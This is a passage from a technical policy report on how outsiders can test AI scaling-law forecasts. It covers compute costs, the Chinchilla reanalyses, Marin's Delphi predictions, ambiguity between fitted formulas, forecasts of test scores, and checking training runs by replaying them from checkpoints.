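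Training all 72 models took less than half as much compute as training Chinchilla. At 35 per cent utilisation, it would take about 202,000 GPU-hours and cost $570,000 at the index price. All of Isambard-AI could train the models in a day and a half, and the largest AIRR award in 2026 would have covered the work nearly seven times. Much of the compute went on training more than one model for each of the eight combinations of size and data. Training only one for each would have taken about 22,500 GPU-hours.

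Most of this work probably didn't run on public machines, however. Anthropic's researchers designed and ran the experiments with the 72 models. The paper doesn't name who supplied the computing, but Anthropic is the most likely supplier. According to the paper, a second set of experiments used Baskerville, a publicly funded machine at the University of Birmingham, to continue training Pythia, an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The paper also acknowledges Isambard-AI, without saying which experiments used it.

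The Pythia experiments needed far less computing because the researchers started from checkpoints that Pythia's developers had saved. A typical experiment ran for 300 training steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, which would take an H100 about 21 hours. Training one of the 13-billion-parameter models from scratch would take the same chip more than 16,000 hours.

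## What have outsiders found when they tested scaling laws themselves?

Outsiders have found mistakes in published scaling laws, explained why two famous ones disagreed, and shown that small training runs can predict the loss of a much larger one. In the best-documented case, Marin's Delphi project, a forecast published in advance came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss of a run about 300 times larger than any in the fit. That run used 10²³ FLOP, about one five-thousandth of the estimated compute for Grok 4. Marin was also predicting the loss of its own model, trained with its own recipe. The result is good evidence that such forecasts can work, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's or Meta's do.

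### Mistakes in published numbers

Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the Chinchilla constants were wrong using only a graph. Researchers usually fit the formula by starting from many guesses at its five constants and using a program to improve each guess until the error stops falling. Mlodozeniec and Frei list starting values for the original procedure that make 4,500 combinations. An ordinary computer can work through them, so the reanalysis needed practically no GPU-hours. But if the program stops too soon, as it did for Hoffmann and colleagues, even the best of the 4,500 results can be far from correct.

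The original constants also conflicted with the design of Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. With those constants, the lowest loss for Chinchilla's compute budget comes at about 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. With the corrected constants, it comes at about 73 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's actual values.

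A developer who used the original constants to choose a model's size would have wasted fairly little compute. According to the corrected formula, a 41-billion-parameter model would need roughly an eighth more compute to match Chinchilla's loss. Loss changes slowly near the best size, so a model can be much too small or too large without needing much more compute. The same constants caused a far larger error when used to predict Chinchilla's loss, equivalent to about a factor of ten in compute.

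In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Xu, Elmatad and colleagues (2026) found a fault in another of the Chinchilla paper's three methods. In this method, researchers train models of several sizes, each with the same compute budget. Models that are too small or too large for the budget do worse, so a graph of loss against the logarithm of model size is U-shaped. The researchers fit a parabola to the U and take its lowest point as the best size. They repeat this with bigger budgets to see how the best size grows.

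A parabola is symmetric, but under the Chinchilla formula the U is symmetric only if the exponents a and b are equal. When they differ, the parabola's lowest point can lie to one side of the true minimum. Xu and colleagues found such errors even in artificial data without noise, so training more models of the same sizes wouldn't remove them. They then applied their analysis to data Meta had published for Llama 3 and concluded that the method would give the largest model too few parameters. They equate this shortfall with 6.5 per cent of the model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That 6.5 per cent is 25 times as much compute as the largest Delphi run used.

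### Why two famous laws disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of a larger computing budget on a bigger model, while Hoffmann and colleagues advised them to increase model size and data equally. To find out why they disagreed, Porian and colleagues (2024) had to train their own models. They traced the disagreement to several choices that affect small models most, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), including how researchers count parameters, how long they take to raise the learning rate at the start of a run, and whether they tune the settings for each model size.

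Delphi's models show why it matters which parameters are counted. A language model typically has two large tables with an entry for every token in its vocabulary, one for reading tokens and one for predicting them. Based on the dimensions Marin publishes, these tables hold 13 per cent of the parameters in a 6.7-billion-parameter Delphi model and 6 per cent in the 25-billion-parameter one. The larger model has 3.7 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but 4.0 times as many if the tables are left out. A researcher who leaves them out will therefore conclude that models should grow faster than they need to. The effect is stronger in smaller models, where the tables can make up most of the total.

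The other choices distort the curve in a similar way. If every run raises its learning rate over the same number of steps, this warm-up can take up much of a short run but little of a long one. Shortening the warm-up and adjusting the learning rate and batch size to each model lowered the loss of small models considerably but barely helped larger ones. The original settings had therefore exaggerated the benefit of a bigger model. After Porian and colleagues corrected these choices, their results agreed closely with the Chinchilla law.

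Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to how the learning rate was reduced during training. Porian and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla law without reducing it, so that explanation was probably wrong. Keeping the learning rate constant also saved computing, because a single long run gives usable results at many different lengths. The saving roughly offset the computing used to search for good settings, which was about as much as the ladder itself used. A public programme that budgets only for the runs on the final graph would therefore leave out about half the computing required.

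### How many small runs a fit needs

According to Lourie and colleagues, a survey of published scaling laws found that many are hard to reproduce and that those based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. Lourie and colleagues suspected that researchers hadn't tuned their small models well enough. They fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 million to 134 million to check the fits, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. At each size, they tried many combinations of settings and kept the best results. (Two of the four researchers work only at Meta, so this isn't a fully outside test.)

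With 4 combinations per size, the losses didn't follow any visible law. With 16, they were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law became clear, but it predicted larger models poorly. It was accurate only with 256.

Small models need this much searching because few combinations of settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Researchers choosing combinations at random would need 16 tries with the smallest model, but only 4 with the larger one, to have a 73 per cent chance of at least one result that close.

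Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable scaling law from each. This doesn't necessarily contradict Porian and colleagues, because several formulas can predict loss about equally well and still give different best model sizes for a given budget. The two groups also differ on the learning rate because they asked different questions. Porian and colleagues could find the right balance of model size and data without reducing the learning rate, but in Lourie and colleagues' newer study, reducing it cut the squared error in predicted loss by 98 per cent.

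Tests at this scale are cheap. A 4-million-parameter model trains in less than an hour on one GPU, so training 256 of them would take less than 256 GPU-hours and cost at most about $720 at the H100 index price. David Baker's 5,000-hour NAIRR grant would cover those hours nearly 20 times.

These small models are also very far from the frontier. Training even the 268-million-parameter test model at 20 tokens per parameter takes only 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 1/12,000 of the largest Delphi run. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors add up when researchers extrapolate from such models. They recommend using small models to understand how a design behaves as it grows, then confirming the conclusion at larger sizes. For example, they compared two positions for the layers that keep a model's internal values in a stable range, and found that one works better as models grow. An outsider could use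 the same approach to check a developer's claim that one published design scales better than another, but it would be a poor way to check the loss of a frontier run.

### What went wrong before Delphi

Marin, which began at Stanford University, publishes its code, data recipes and experiments, including the failures. In summer 2025 it trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 6.4 trillion tokens, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). That took around 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twelve times as much as the largest Delphi run. One full-time research engineer kept the training run going, with advice from a few PhD students.

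After about 70,000 training steps, the loss began to jump. The team tried limiting unusually large updates, skipping bad steps, rebuilding the optimiser's internal state and switching to other optimisers, but none of this worked. The team then moved the partly trained model to a slightly different architecture that adds a step to keep certain internal values within bounds, and the jumps stopped.

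Marin found two more problems near the end. A stored mathematics dataset was contaminated, and the program that shuffled the training data had a fault that shifted the loss. The team fixed both and repeated the last stage of training.

The finished model outperformed the previous best fully open model, Olmo 2 32B, on 32 of 42 tests. But the training run would have been a poor test of a scaling law. Marin changed the recipe during training, and a ladder of small runs could have predicted the result only if it had included the same changes. Researchers who want to test a forecast have to keep the recipe fixed, even when they see a way to improve the model.

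### The Delphi forecast

For Delphi, Marin wrote its recipe as a set of rules that turn any compute budget into a complete design. The architecture includes the same step that fixed the instability in the 32-billion-parameter run. The data mixture stays the same at every size, while a formula adjusts the learning rate. The formula includes the factor (2.5 billion / T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens. This factor is 0.74 for a run on 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for the largest run, on 628 billion.

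*Meta Models* reports that Delphi's search for good optimiser settings took 3,737 runs, separate from the 88 runs of the scaling suite. The search varied seven settings across 24 combinations of model width, batch size and number of tokens.

Marin used 81 of the 88 runs for the fit and the other seven to test it. At each small budget, it trained models of several sizes, including some that didn't suit the budget. For example, one run of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 7 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. Such runs help show which size is best for the budget. The seven test runs covered only three budgets, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, because Marin repeated some of them with different random starting points.

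Marin's largest test run trained a model with 25 billion parameters. The team published its forecast of the final loss before training, so it couldn't try several formulas and keep whichever one matched the result. The forecast was off by less than 0.2 per cent.

Loss changes so slowly with compute that an error of 0.2 per cent is larger than it sounds. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, going from 3 × 10²⁰ to 10²³ FLOP would lower the loss from about 2.42 to 2.03, although Delphi's actual losses will differ because it uses different data. A forecast of no improvement would be off by only 19 per cent. On this scale, Marin's error is about 0.004, which is 1 per cent of the expected improvement and corresponds to about 11 per cent of the run's compute. The forecast was still very accurate, and much more accurate than the original Chinchilla constants were for Chinchilla itself.

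Marin says the forecast used "300× less compute" than the run it predicted, but that figure counts only the largest of the 81 runs in the fit. If all 81 had been that large, they would have taken about 20,000 GPU-hours at 35 per cent utilisation. If their compute budgets were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the total would be closer to 5,000. The predicted run would take about 80,000, so the 81 runs together used perhaps a sixteenth to a quarter as much compute, not counting the 3,737 runs in the search for settings.

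### Forecasting abilities was harder

Marin also forecast scores on tests of general knowledge, programming and mathematics. Its models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOP did little better than guessing, so it used the two-step workaround. It forecast the probability a model would give to correct answers, then converted that probability into a test score using a curve fitted to other developers' models.

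*Hinted Scaling Laws* tested this method on Delphi's models. In one version, the conversion curve came from models that already scored higher than the largest model in the forecast. That curve fitted well, but the forecasts became inaccurate when the fit left out enough of the larger Delphi models. The error arose in predicting the intermediate measure from compute, and it carried over into the predicted score.

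A company training the world's most capable model would have a further problem with that version, because there would be no stronger models to calibrate against. Delphi was well behind the frontier, so Marin could learn from stronger models. The method should therefore work better for an outsider repeating an old result than for a regulator who wants to know what next year's model will be able to do.

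Researchers are also extending Delphi to a later stage of training. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* fits curves to models that receive extra training on mathematics. It fits on models of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and tests on models of 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, extrapolating by a factor of up to 33. Readers can remove the largest models from the fit and see the predictions get worse. It also offers a simpler formula without a minimum loss, but warns that this formula predicts losses that are too low at very large compute.

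### Similar results in particle physics

*Predict before you train* (2026), like Delphi, extrapolated accurately. It fitted a scaling law to models trained on particle physics data, using 136 combinations of budget and model size, with the best learning rate and random starting point for each. The largest budget in the fit was 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The researchers then trained five larger models, using up to 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 113 times as much. The predictions were off by 0.26 per cent on average and 0.66 per cent at worst.

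The largest of the five would take about 270 H100-hours. For so little computing, the result is useful evidence that careful tuning and a fixed recipe can make loss predictable on very different data. But it doesn't help us judge any particular law for language models, because the constants depend on the data.

### Forecasts for mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. Marin has published forecasts for two of its own mixture-of-experts models.

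In spring 2026 Marin started training a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token. The run had the same 10²³ FLOP budget as the largest Delphi run, enough for about 1 trillion tokens. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 before the run started. According to a summary accompanying the post, the actual loss was lower. That is good for a team building a model, but in a test of the scaling law it counts as an error just as a higher loss would, and the size of the error matters more than its direction.

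The second run is much larger, with about 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. *Meta Models*, by researchers outside Marin, compares two forecasts for this run. Marin's official scaling law used only four smaller runs, while the outside forecast also used the first 3.84 per cent of the large run. The outside team fixed its forecast on 25 August 2026 and checked it a month later, when the run was 14.61 per cent complete. Across 14 new measurements, the outside forecast was off by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.058 for Marin's law.

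The comparison isn't quite fair to Marin, because the outside team had already seen the beginning of the run. Without that information, the outside method was off by 0.079 and did worse than Marin's law. The team also settled its scoring rules after the first two new measurements had arrived. The check covers only an early part of training, so it doesn't show whether either forecast of the final loss will be right.

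The outside method needs very little computing. In a separate benchmark in the same paper, it made 1,905 predictions in under two seconds on one GPU. Outsiders could use it to follow a company's run if the company published losses during the run. Giving the method data from the first 20 per cent of the seven Delphi test runs cut its average error by 56 per cent, but improved the forecasts for only four of the seven.

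### What the tests cost and who supplied the computing

Marin trained its earlier models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google says the first model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on chips from its TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers free computing. The 32-billion-parameter model started on TPUs that Google could take back at short notice. When these became scarce, training moved to dedicated TPUs. Marin's model cards for Delphi don't list a computing supplier.

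The clearest known source of computing behind this work is a donation from a company that develops frontier models itself, so Marin's results aren't evidence of what public computing programmes have achieved. The donation doesn't make the results less reliable, because anyone can inspect Marin's code and data.

The computing needed was well within what some public programmes offer. The table compares several of the runs with the largest award in Britain's 2026 open access call, 1.4 million GPU-hours. The figures are for H100s at 35 per cent utilisation, except in the first two rows.

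| Work | GPU-hours | Share of the largest British award |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis of the Chinchilla data | Practically none | 0% |
| 256 runs with 4 million parameters | Under 256 | 0.02% |
| Largest particle physics run | 270 | 0.02% |
| Delphi's 81 small runs | 20,000 at most | 1.4% |
| Largest Delphi run | 80,000 | 6% |
| Marin's 129-billion-parameter run | 80,000 | 6% |
| Marin's 32-billion-parameter run | 990,000 | 70% |

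A British team with the largest award could therefore have repeated Delphi's ladder and its largest run several times over, using Marin's exact recipe, which is public. None of the outside tests re-ran a frontier company's small models with the company's own recipe, because the companies haven't released what outsiders would need.

The remaining gap in compute to the frontier is also larger than the one Delphi extrapolated across. If a team added the largest Delphi run to its fit and extrapolated by another factor of 333, it would reach 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is slightly less compute than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and about 1/15 of the estimate for Grok 4.

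## How far can small experiments speak for a run hundreds of times larger?

Small runs can predict the loss of a much larger one very accurately, as Delphi showed, but that accuracy isn't guaranteed. Formulas that fit the same small runs equally well can give estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differ by a factor of 14 or more. Forecasts of test scores are even less reliable. Small runs with a public recipe also can't show how a company's own data, reinforcement learning or hardware will behave at full scale.

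### Two formulas that agree on the small runs

Suppose a team trains five models with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP and wants to predict the loss of a run with 3 × 10²² FLOP, 300 times as much as the largest. It uses a simple formula in which C is the training compute and E is the lowest possible loss, or floor:

L = E + B × (C / 10¹⁸)^−a

The table compares two sets of constants. The high-floor version has E = 1.90, B = 1.40 and a = 0.184. The low-floor version has E = 1.60, B = 1.69 and a = 0.139.

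| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, high floor | Loss, low floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.300 | 3.290 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.044 | 3.051 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.816 | 2.827 |
| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.649 | 2.653 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.500 | 2.491 |
| 3 × 10²² | 2.110 | 2.003 |

Over the small runs, the two versions never differ by more than 0.011 in loss. Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the Chinchilla graph only to about that precision, so data of that quality couldn't show which version is right. At 3 × 10²² FLOP the gap is ten times as wide. To reach a loss of 2.00, a developer would need 3.2 × 10²² FLOP if the low-floor version is right and 1.7 × 10²⁴ if the high-floor version is right. At the H100 index price, those runs would cost $72,000 and $3.8 million.

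The two versions look alike because a steep curve with a high floor and a shallow curve with a low floor can pass through the same region. The small runs are far above either floor, so they provide little evidence of where the true floor is.

Even if the floor were known, an error in the exponent would still make the prediction wrong. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of this error grows with the logarithm of how many times more compute the large run uses than the small ones. If the exponent a is off by 0.01, the predicted loss above the floor changes by about 1 per cent at 3 times the compute and 6 per cent at 300 times.

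A medium-sized run helps a great deal, because at 10²¹ FLOP the two versions differ by 0.046, four times their largest disagreement over the small runs. Such a run takes about 800 GPU-hours and costs $2,300. More precise measurements also help. In this example, errors in the small runs' losses grow roughly tenfold when extrapolated to the large run, so a team that measured those losses to within 0.001 could forecast the large run's loss to within about 0.01.

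The full Chinchilla formula has separate terms for parameters and data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that a ladder can't reliably determine all five of the formula's constants if every model trains on the same number of tokens per parameter. For example, if both exponents are 0.35, A = 400 and B = 2,000 give practically the same loss as A = 800 and B = 859 for every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, whatever its size. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 1,875 tokens per parameter, like the smallest Llama 3, the predicted losses differ by 0.11. A team that wants to forecast such models therefore has to vary the ratio in its small runs, as Delphi's ladder does.

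### Equally good fits on real ladders

Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for this kind of ambiguity in four real ladders. Their data included 123 of the Chinchilla runs, along with runs by Meta, Apple and the Delphi team.

| Ladder | Runs in the fit | Largest run (FLOP) | 300 times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 81 | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 3 × 10²¹ | 9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 10²² | 3 × 10²⁴ |
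| Apple | 149 | 3.8 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

For each ladder, they fitted the Chinchilla formula with the standard procedure, starting from 3,125 combinations of constants. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the best fit, and kept the ones with the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the compute. Depending on the ladder, the two extremes differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

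Better fitting would narrow this range. On the four ladders, the standard procedure's fitting error was between 2 and 180 per cent above the minimum, so some alternatives match the data better than the standard answer. More starting points usually narrowed the range, though on the Llama 3 data, 32 starting points found a better fit than 3,125. But the search for extreme predictions could have missed some, so the true ranges may be wider.

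To test whether predictions can remain ambiguous when curves fit almost perfectly, Mlodozeniec and Frei also made up a ladder of ten losses with 2 per cent noise. Two simple power laws fitted it with errors within 0.12 per cent of each other, but their estimates of the compute needed differed 75-fold at 300 times the largest run. The researchers chose the underlying curve to produce this result, so it shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

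Calculating the full range of forecasts for that artificial ladder took about two minutes on 60 processor cores. The researchers had too little computing power to do the same for the five-constant Chinchilla formula at the precision they wanted. But a rough search like the one on the four real ladders needs no GPUs, so any outsider could run it on a developer's forecast if the developer published the losses of its small runs.

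Developers also extrapolate further than 300-fold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used about 3,800 times the compute of the largest run in this Llama 3 ladder.

### Why Delphi's forecast could still succeed

Marin predicted the loss of Delphi's largest run to within 0.2 per cent, even though Delphi is one of the four ambiguous ladders. Part of the explanation is that the error is measured in loss, and a wide range in compute corresponds to a fairly narrow range in loss. Near 10²³ FLOP, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 14-fold difference in compute changes the loss by about 0.08, or 4 per cent, and a 146-fold difference changes it by about 6 per cent.

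The range also includes the most extreme fits that match the data, while a forecaster publishes only one fit. Marin's choice was close to the truth, though the small runs didn't guarantee that it would be. A forecast picked at random from a band 4 per cent wide would land within 0.2 per cent of the true loss about one time in ten. Delphi's result is therefore decent evidence that a fixed recipe, well-tuned small runs and a sensible fitting method do better than chance. Measuring how much better would require several more forecasts, with the failures published too.

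The accuracy of a prediction depends on how the small runs are chosen and how their results are extrapolated. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compared methods for both, using a statistical model of the results of more than 1,000 real language-model runs. The methods used runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP to predict the loss at 20 times that compute. The Chinchilla formula was more accurate when the runs followed a fixed grid, while a simpler power law was more accurate when a program chose each run based on the earlier ones. No combination was best for both language models and models that match images with text.

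Simulating 100 training runs this way takes 17 seconds of processor time, while actually training them would take about 3,500 GPU-hours on A100s. Researchers with almost no computing power can therefore compare forecasting methods, but only at scales far below the frontier.

### From loss to test scores

Even a perfect forecast of loss is not enough to predict what a model will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores followed a straight line, after a suitable transformation of the loss, in 18 of them (39 per cent). In the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to fit a line.

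That percentage applies to one simple kind of formula and one set of models. Scores that jump may still be predictable with an S-shaped curve if some of the small models are already past the start of the jump. But the same study found that seemingly minor choices could change the trend. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, the ranking of two training datasets depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on program code. On Commonsense QA, scores rose and fell in one set of experiments and improved smoothly in another, which differed in the number of answer choices and in other ways. If an outsider's forecast disagrees with a company's, the two sides first have to rule out differences like these.

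Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They work mostly at Apple, whose ladder appears in the table above. They skipped loss altogether and fitted the share of correct answers, Q, directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted Q so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula on runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 tests, the predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They left out models that scored less than 5 points above guessing, but a small ladder often has only such models.

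Extrapolating much further is riskier. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) fitted formulas to models trained with less compute and partly trained checkpoints, then tested how well they predicted the score of the largest model in Pythia, an open model family, on 128 GSM8K problems. Forecasts from compute were reliable only when the fit included a model within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. When the score counted a problem as solved if any of 10,000 attempts was correct, the limit was closer to a factor of 30.

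If that limit applied to other models, a team that used most of the largest British award on one run of 10²⁴ FLOP could forecast scores only for models trained with up to about 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. The team would have no basis for extrapolating scores on tests that a 10²⁴ FLOP model can't do at all.

### Giving small models part of the answer

*Hinted Scaling Laws* offers a way around that last problem. Small Delphi models solve almost no GSM8K problems, so researchers at Stanford gave them varying amounts of help. In one version, the model sees the beginning of a worked solution, and in another, it sees a solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger "teacher" model that has the full solution influences each token the small model writes.

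Scores rose smoothly with more help, and extra help had a similar effect to extra training compute. The researchers therefore fitted one formula to both, then set the help to zero to predict a larger model's score on the normal test. Using the teacher and Delphi models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the 10²³ FLOP model's score of 25.9 per cent to within 3 percentage points. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

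The researchers repeated the forecast with nine different cut-offs for the largest model in the fit, and the average error was 3.3 points, so the result didn't depend on one lucky choice of small models. But they needed several models with different random starting points at each budget, because with only one, the average error rose to 10.2 points. The extra models they trained would take less than 6,000 H100-hours at 35 per cent utilisation, which a British team could get from a single Gateway award.

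The evidence is still thin. The researchers studied five model families, but only Delphi had been built by its developer as a ladder with one data recipe, and they predicted its scores on only one test. The method also needs problems with reliable worked solutions, so it suits school maths but would be harder to apply to the abilities that worry regulators most, such as carrying out a long cyberattack. For those, the researchers suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, but they haven't tried it.

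### What a public recipe can't show

A ladder predicts the results of its own recipe. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which trained a neural network to forecast test scores, found that conventional formulas failed badly on architectures they hadn't been fitted to. A company's secret recipe may differ from a public one in architecture, data and optimiser at once.

Published recipes give different estimates of the best model size, and not only in the Kaplan and Chinchilla papers. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, Zhao and Ren (2026) cite a 2024 study using filtered data whose estimates imply a model 19 to 27 times larger for 300 times the compute, compared with 17 times under the Chinchilla results. Zhao and Ren argue that the growth rate of the best size changes with scale. If so, even a perfect fit to small runs would give a slightly wrong best size for large ones.

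Small runs also have more data than they can use. At the Chinchilla ratio, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP takes about 18 billion tokens, but one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 41 trillion, nearly three times as many as Apertus was trained on. A company that runs short of good text may have to repeat some of it or generate more. The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new. It also implies that a bigger model is always better for a given amount of data, but a model that is much too big can memorise its training text and do worse on anything else. Outsiders can imitate a shortage by training small models on repeated passes through a limited dataset. That would show how repetition affects models trained with their own recipe, but they still wouldn't know how good a company's remaining text was.

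Some faults rarely appear in small runs. If each chip fails once every five years on average, an 800-hour run on a single chip has about a 2 per cent chance of a failure. At the same rate, a run on 186,000 chips, the number needed to repeat Grok 4's run in 90 days, would have about 100 failures a day. The company must recover from each one without damaging the model, and a chip that silently produces wrong numbers may be worse than one that stops. Training can also become unstable in long runs, as it did for Marin's 32-billion-parameter model. A scaling law describes what happens if training goes well, so it doesn't predict whether a large run will have these problems.

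### Reinforcement learning needs its own tests

Even the smallest useful runs in a scaling ladder for reinforcement learning need a lot of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to models' success rates as they trained on tasks. Each curve has a ceiling, the success rate a method would approach with unlimited compute. Results from early in training made the fits unstable, so the study generally began each fit after about 1,500 GPU-hours. That is 15 times the GPU-hours needed to pretrain a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens.

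A public team comparing ten methods at 15,000 GPU-hours each would use 150,000 GPU-hours, about 11 per cent of the largest British award. It could start from a pretrained open model, so a large public grant could easily cover the work, but knowing how far to trust the scaling curve is harder.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of its reinforcement-learning runs, one with a ceiling on scores and one in which scores rise steadily with the logarithm of GPU-hours. Both fitted the training results well. The study then extended both to step 350, less than twice as far. The choice of formula matters much more when extrapolating further. If a model scores 50 per cent and gains 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute, the formula without a ceiling predicts about 75 per cent at 300 times the compute, while a formula with a ceiling of 60 per cent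 can never predict more than 60. Smooth gains over the range a developer has tested are therefore weak evidence of how long they will last.

Long-range forecasts sometimes work in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained systems to play two computer games and accurately predicted results for runs up to 100 times larger. Ratings based on comparisons between players were much easier to predict than average game scores. For one game, though, the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute. Neither game involved a language model, so the study supports trying such forecasts for language models but doesn't show that they would succeed.

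### What would count against a developer's claim

Outsiders can test a broad claim more easily than a narrow one. If a developer claims that language models in general will keep following a scaling law, any competent ladder of training runs that departs from the law is evidence against the claim. A public ladder can't refute a claim that covers only the developer's own secret recipe.

| Result | What it counts against | How the developer could explain it away |
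|---|---|---|
| The developer's own small runs, repeated with its recipe, give clearly different losses | The published data and every forecast based on them | Only by finding a mistake in the repeat or large random variation between runs |
| The published small runs allow a wide range of forecasts | The precision the developer claimed | By publishing more or better runs |
| A large run falls outside the margin of a pre-registered forecast | The scaling law for that recipe | By pointing to changes made during training, unless it had agreed to count them |
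| A public ladder with a different recipe levels off early | Claims about scaling in general | By saying that its own recipe is better |
| Several public ladders with different recipes level off at a similar point | The same claims, much more strongly | By showing its own runs beyond that point |
| Small public models lack an ability | Almost nothing | By saying that the ability appears only in larger models |

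Meta claims, for example, that its Muse Spark recipe needs less than a tenth of Llama 4 Maverick's compute. If outsiders repeated Meta's small runs and found only a threefold saving, that would be strong evidence against the claim. If they instead tried every idea in the scientific literature and got the same result, Meta could reply that they had missed its best ideas. As long as Meta keeps the recipe secret, outsiders can say the claim is unsupported but can't show that it's false.

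Outsiders can refute a developer's forecast only if the developer also publishes which text it will measure the loss on, how much compute the run will use, which changes to the recipe are allowed and how large an error would count as a failure. Without that error threshold, a developer can present almost any result as a success.

A forecast's margin of error should be stated in compute as well as loss. If the corrected Chinchilla formula held at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a run at the usual 20 tokens per parameter would have a loss of 1.864. The same formula predicts a loss 1 per cent higher, 1.883, for a run of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the larger run had a loss of 1.883, the developer could truthfully say that its forecast was accurate to within 1 per cent, even though the formula predicts that loss for less than a sixth of the compute.

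## Can a frontier run be checked without repeating it?

With a company's help, outsiders can test much of what it says about a frontier run using about 1 per cent of the run's computing. They can re-run random stretches of the run from saved checkpoints, or repeat the company's small runs with its own recipe. Both checks need data and code that companies keep secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to show some of this material to outside evaluators, mainly to study safety and the speed of progress. The public sees only part of what the evaluators find.

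### How a replay works

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved partway through training. A checker can load one, train on the data the developer says came next, and see whether the result matches the following checkpoint. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed this as a way to prove who trained a model. The developer keeps the checkpoints, a list of the data used between them, digital signatures of that data, and settings such as the architecture and optimiser.

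*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs. Developers would store a similar record, called a training transcript, for every model. Their chips would also save occasional snapshots of the parameters in memory. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and developers would have to produce a transcript that explains each snapshot. Inspectors could then establish how much compute a run used, what data went into it and what share of the steps used reinforcement learning.

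A company making a scaling claim could train its ladder three times and hand over transcripts for only the best one. The snapshots might reveal the other two, which those transcripts would not, but inspectors could easily miss small runs because they occupy few chips for a short time. Shavit also notes that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe how to check a transcript of a training run. Before training, the developer commits to the random numbers that set the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. It saves checkpoints as usual and later gives the checker the transcript, which includes the data, code and checkpoints. The checker should choose which stretches of training to replay only after receiving the transcript, so that the developer can't prepare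 those stretches specially.

A replay never matches exactly, so the checker needs a measure of how far off it is:

error = ‖R − S‖ / ½(‖R − P‖ + ‖S − P‖)

P is the checkpoint at the start of the stretch, S is the saved checkpoint at the end, and R is the checker's result. The bars mean distance across all the parameters. If R and S are both 10 units from P and 0.5 units from each other, the error is 5 per cent. The checker accepts the stretch if the error is below an agreed limit.

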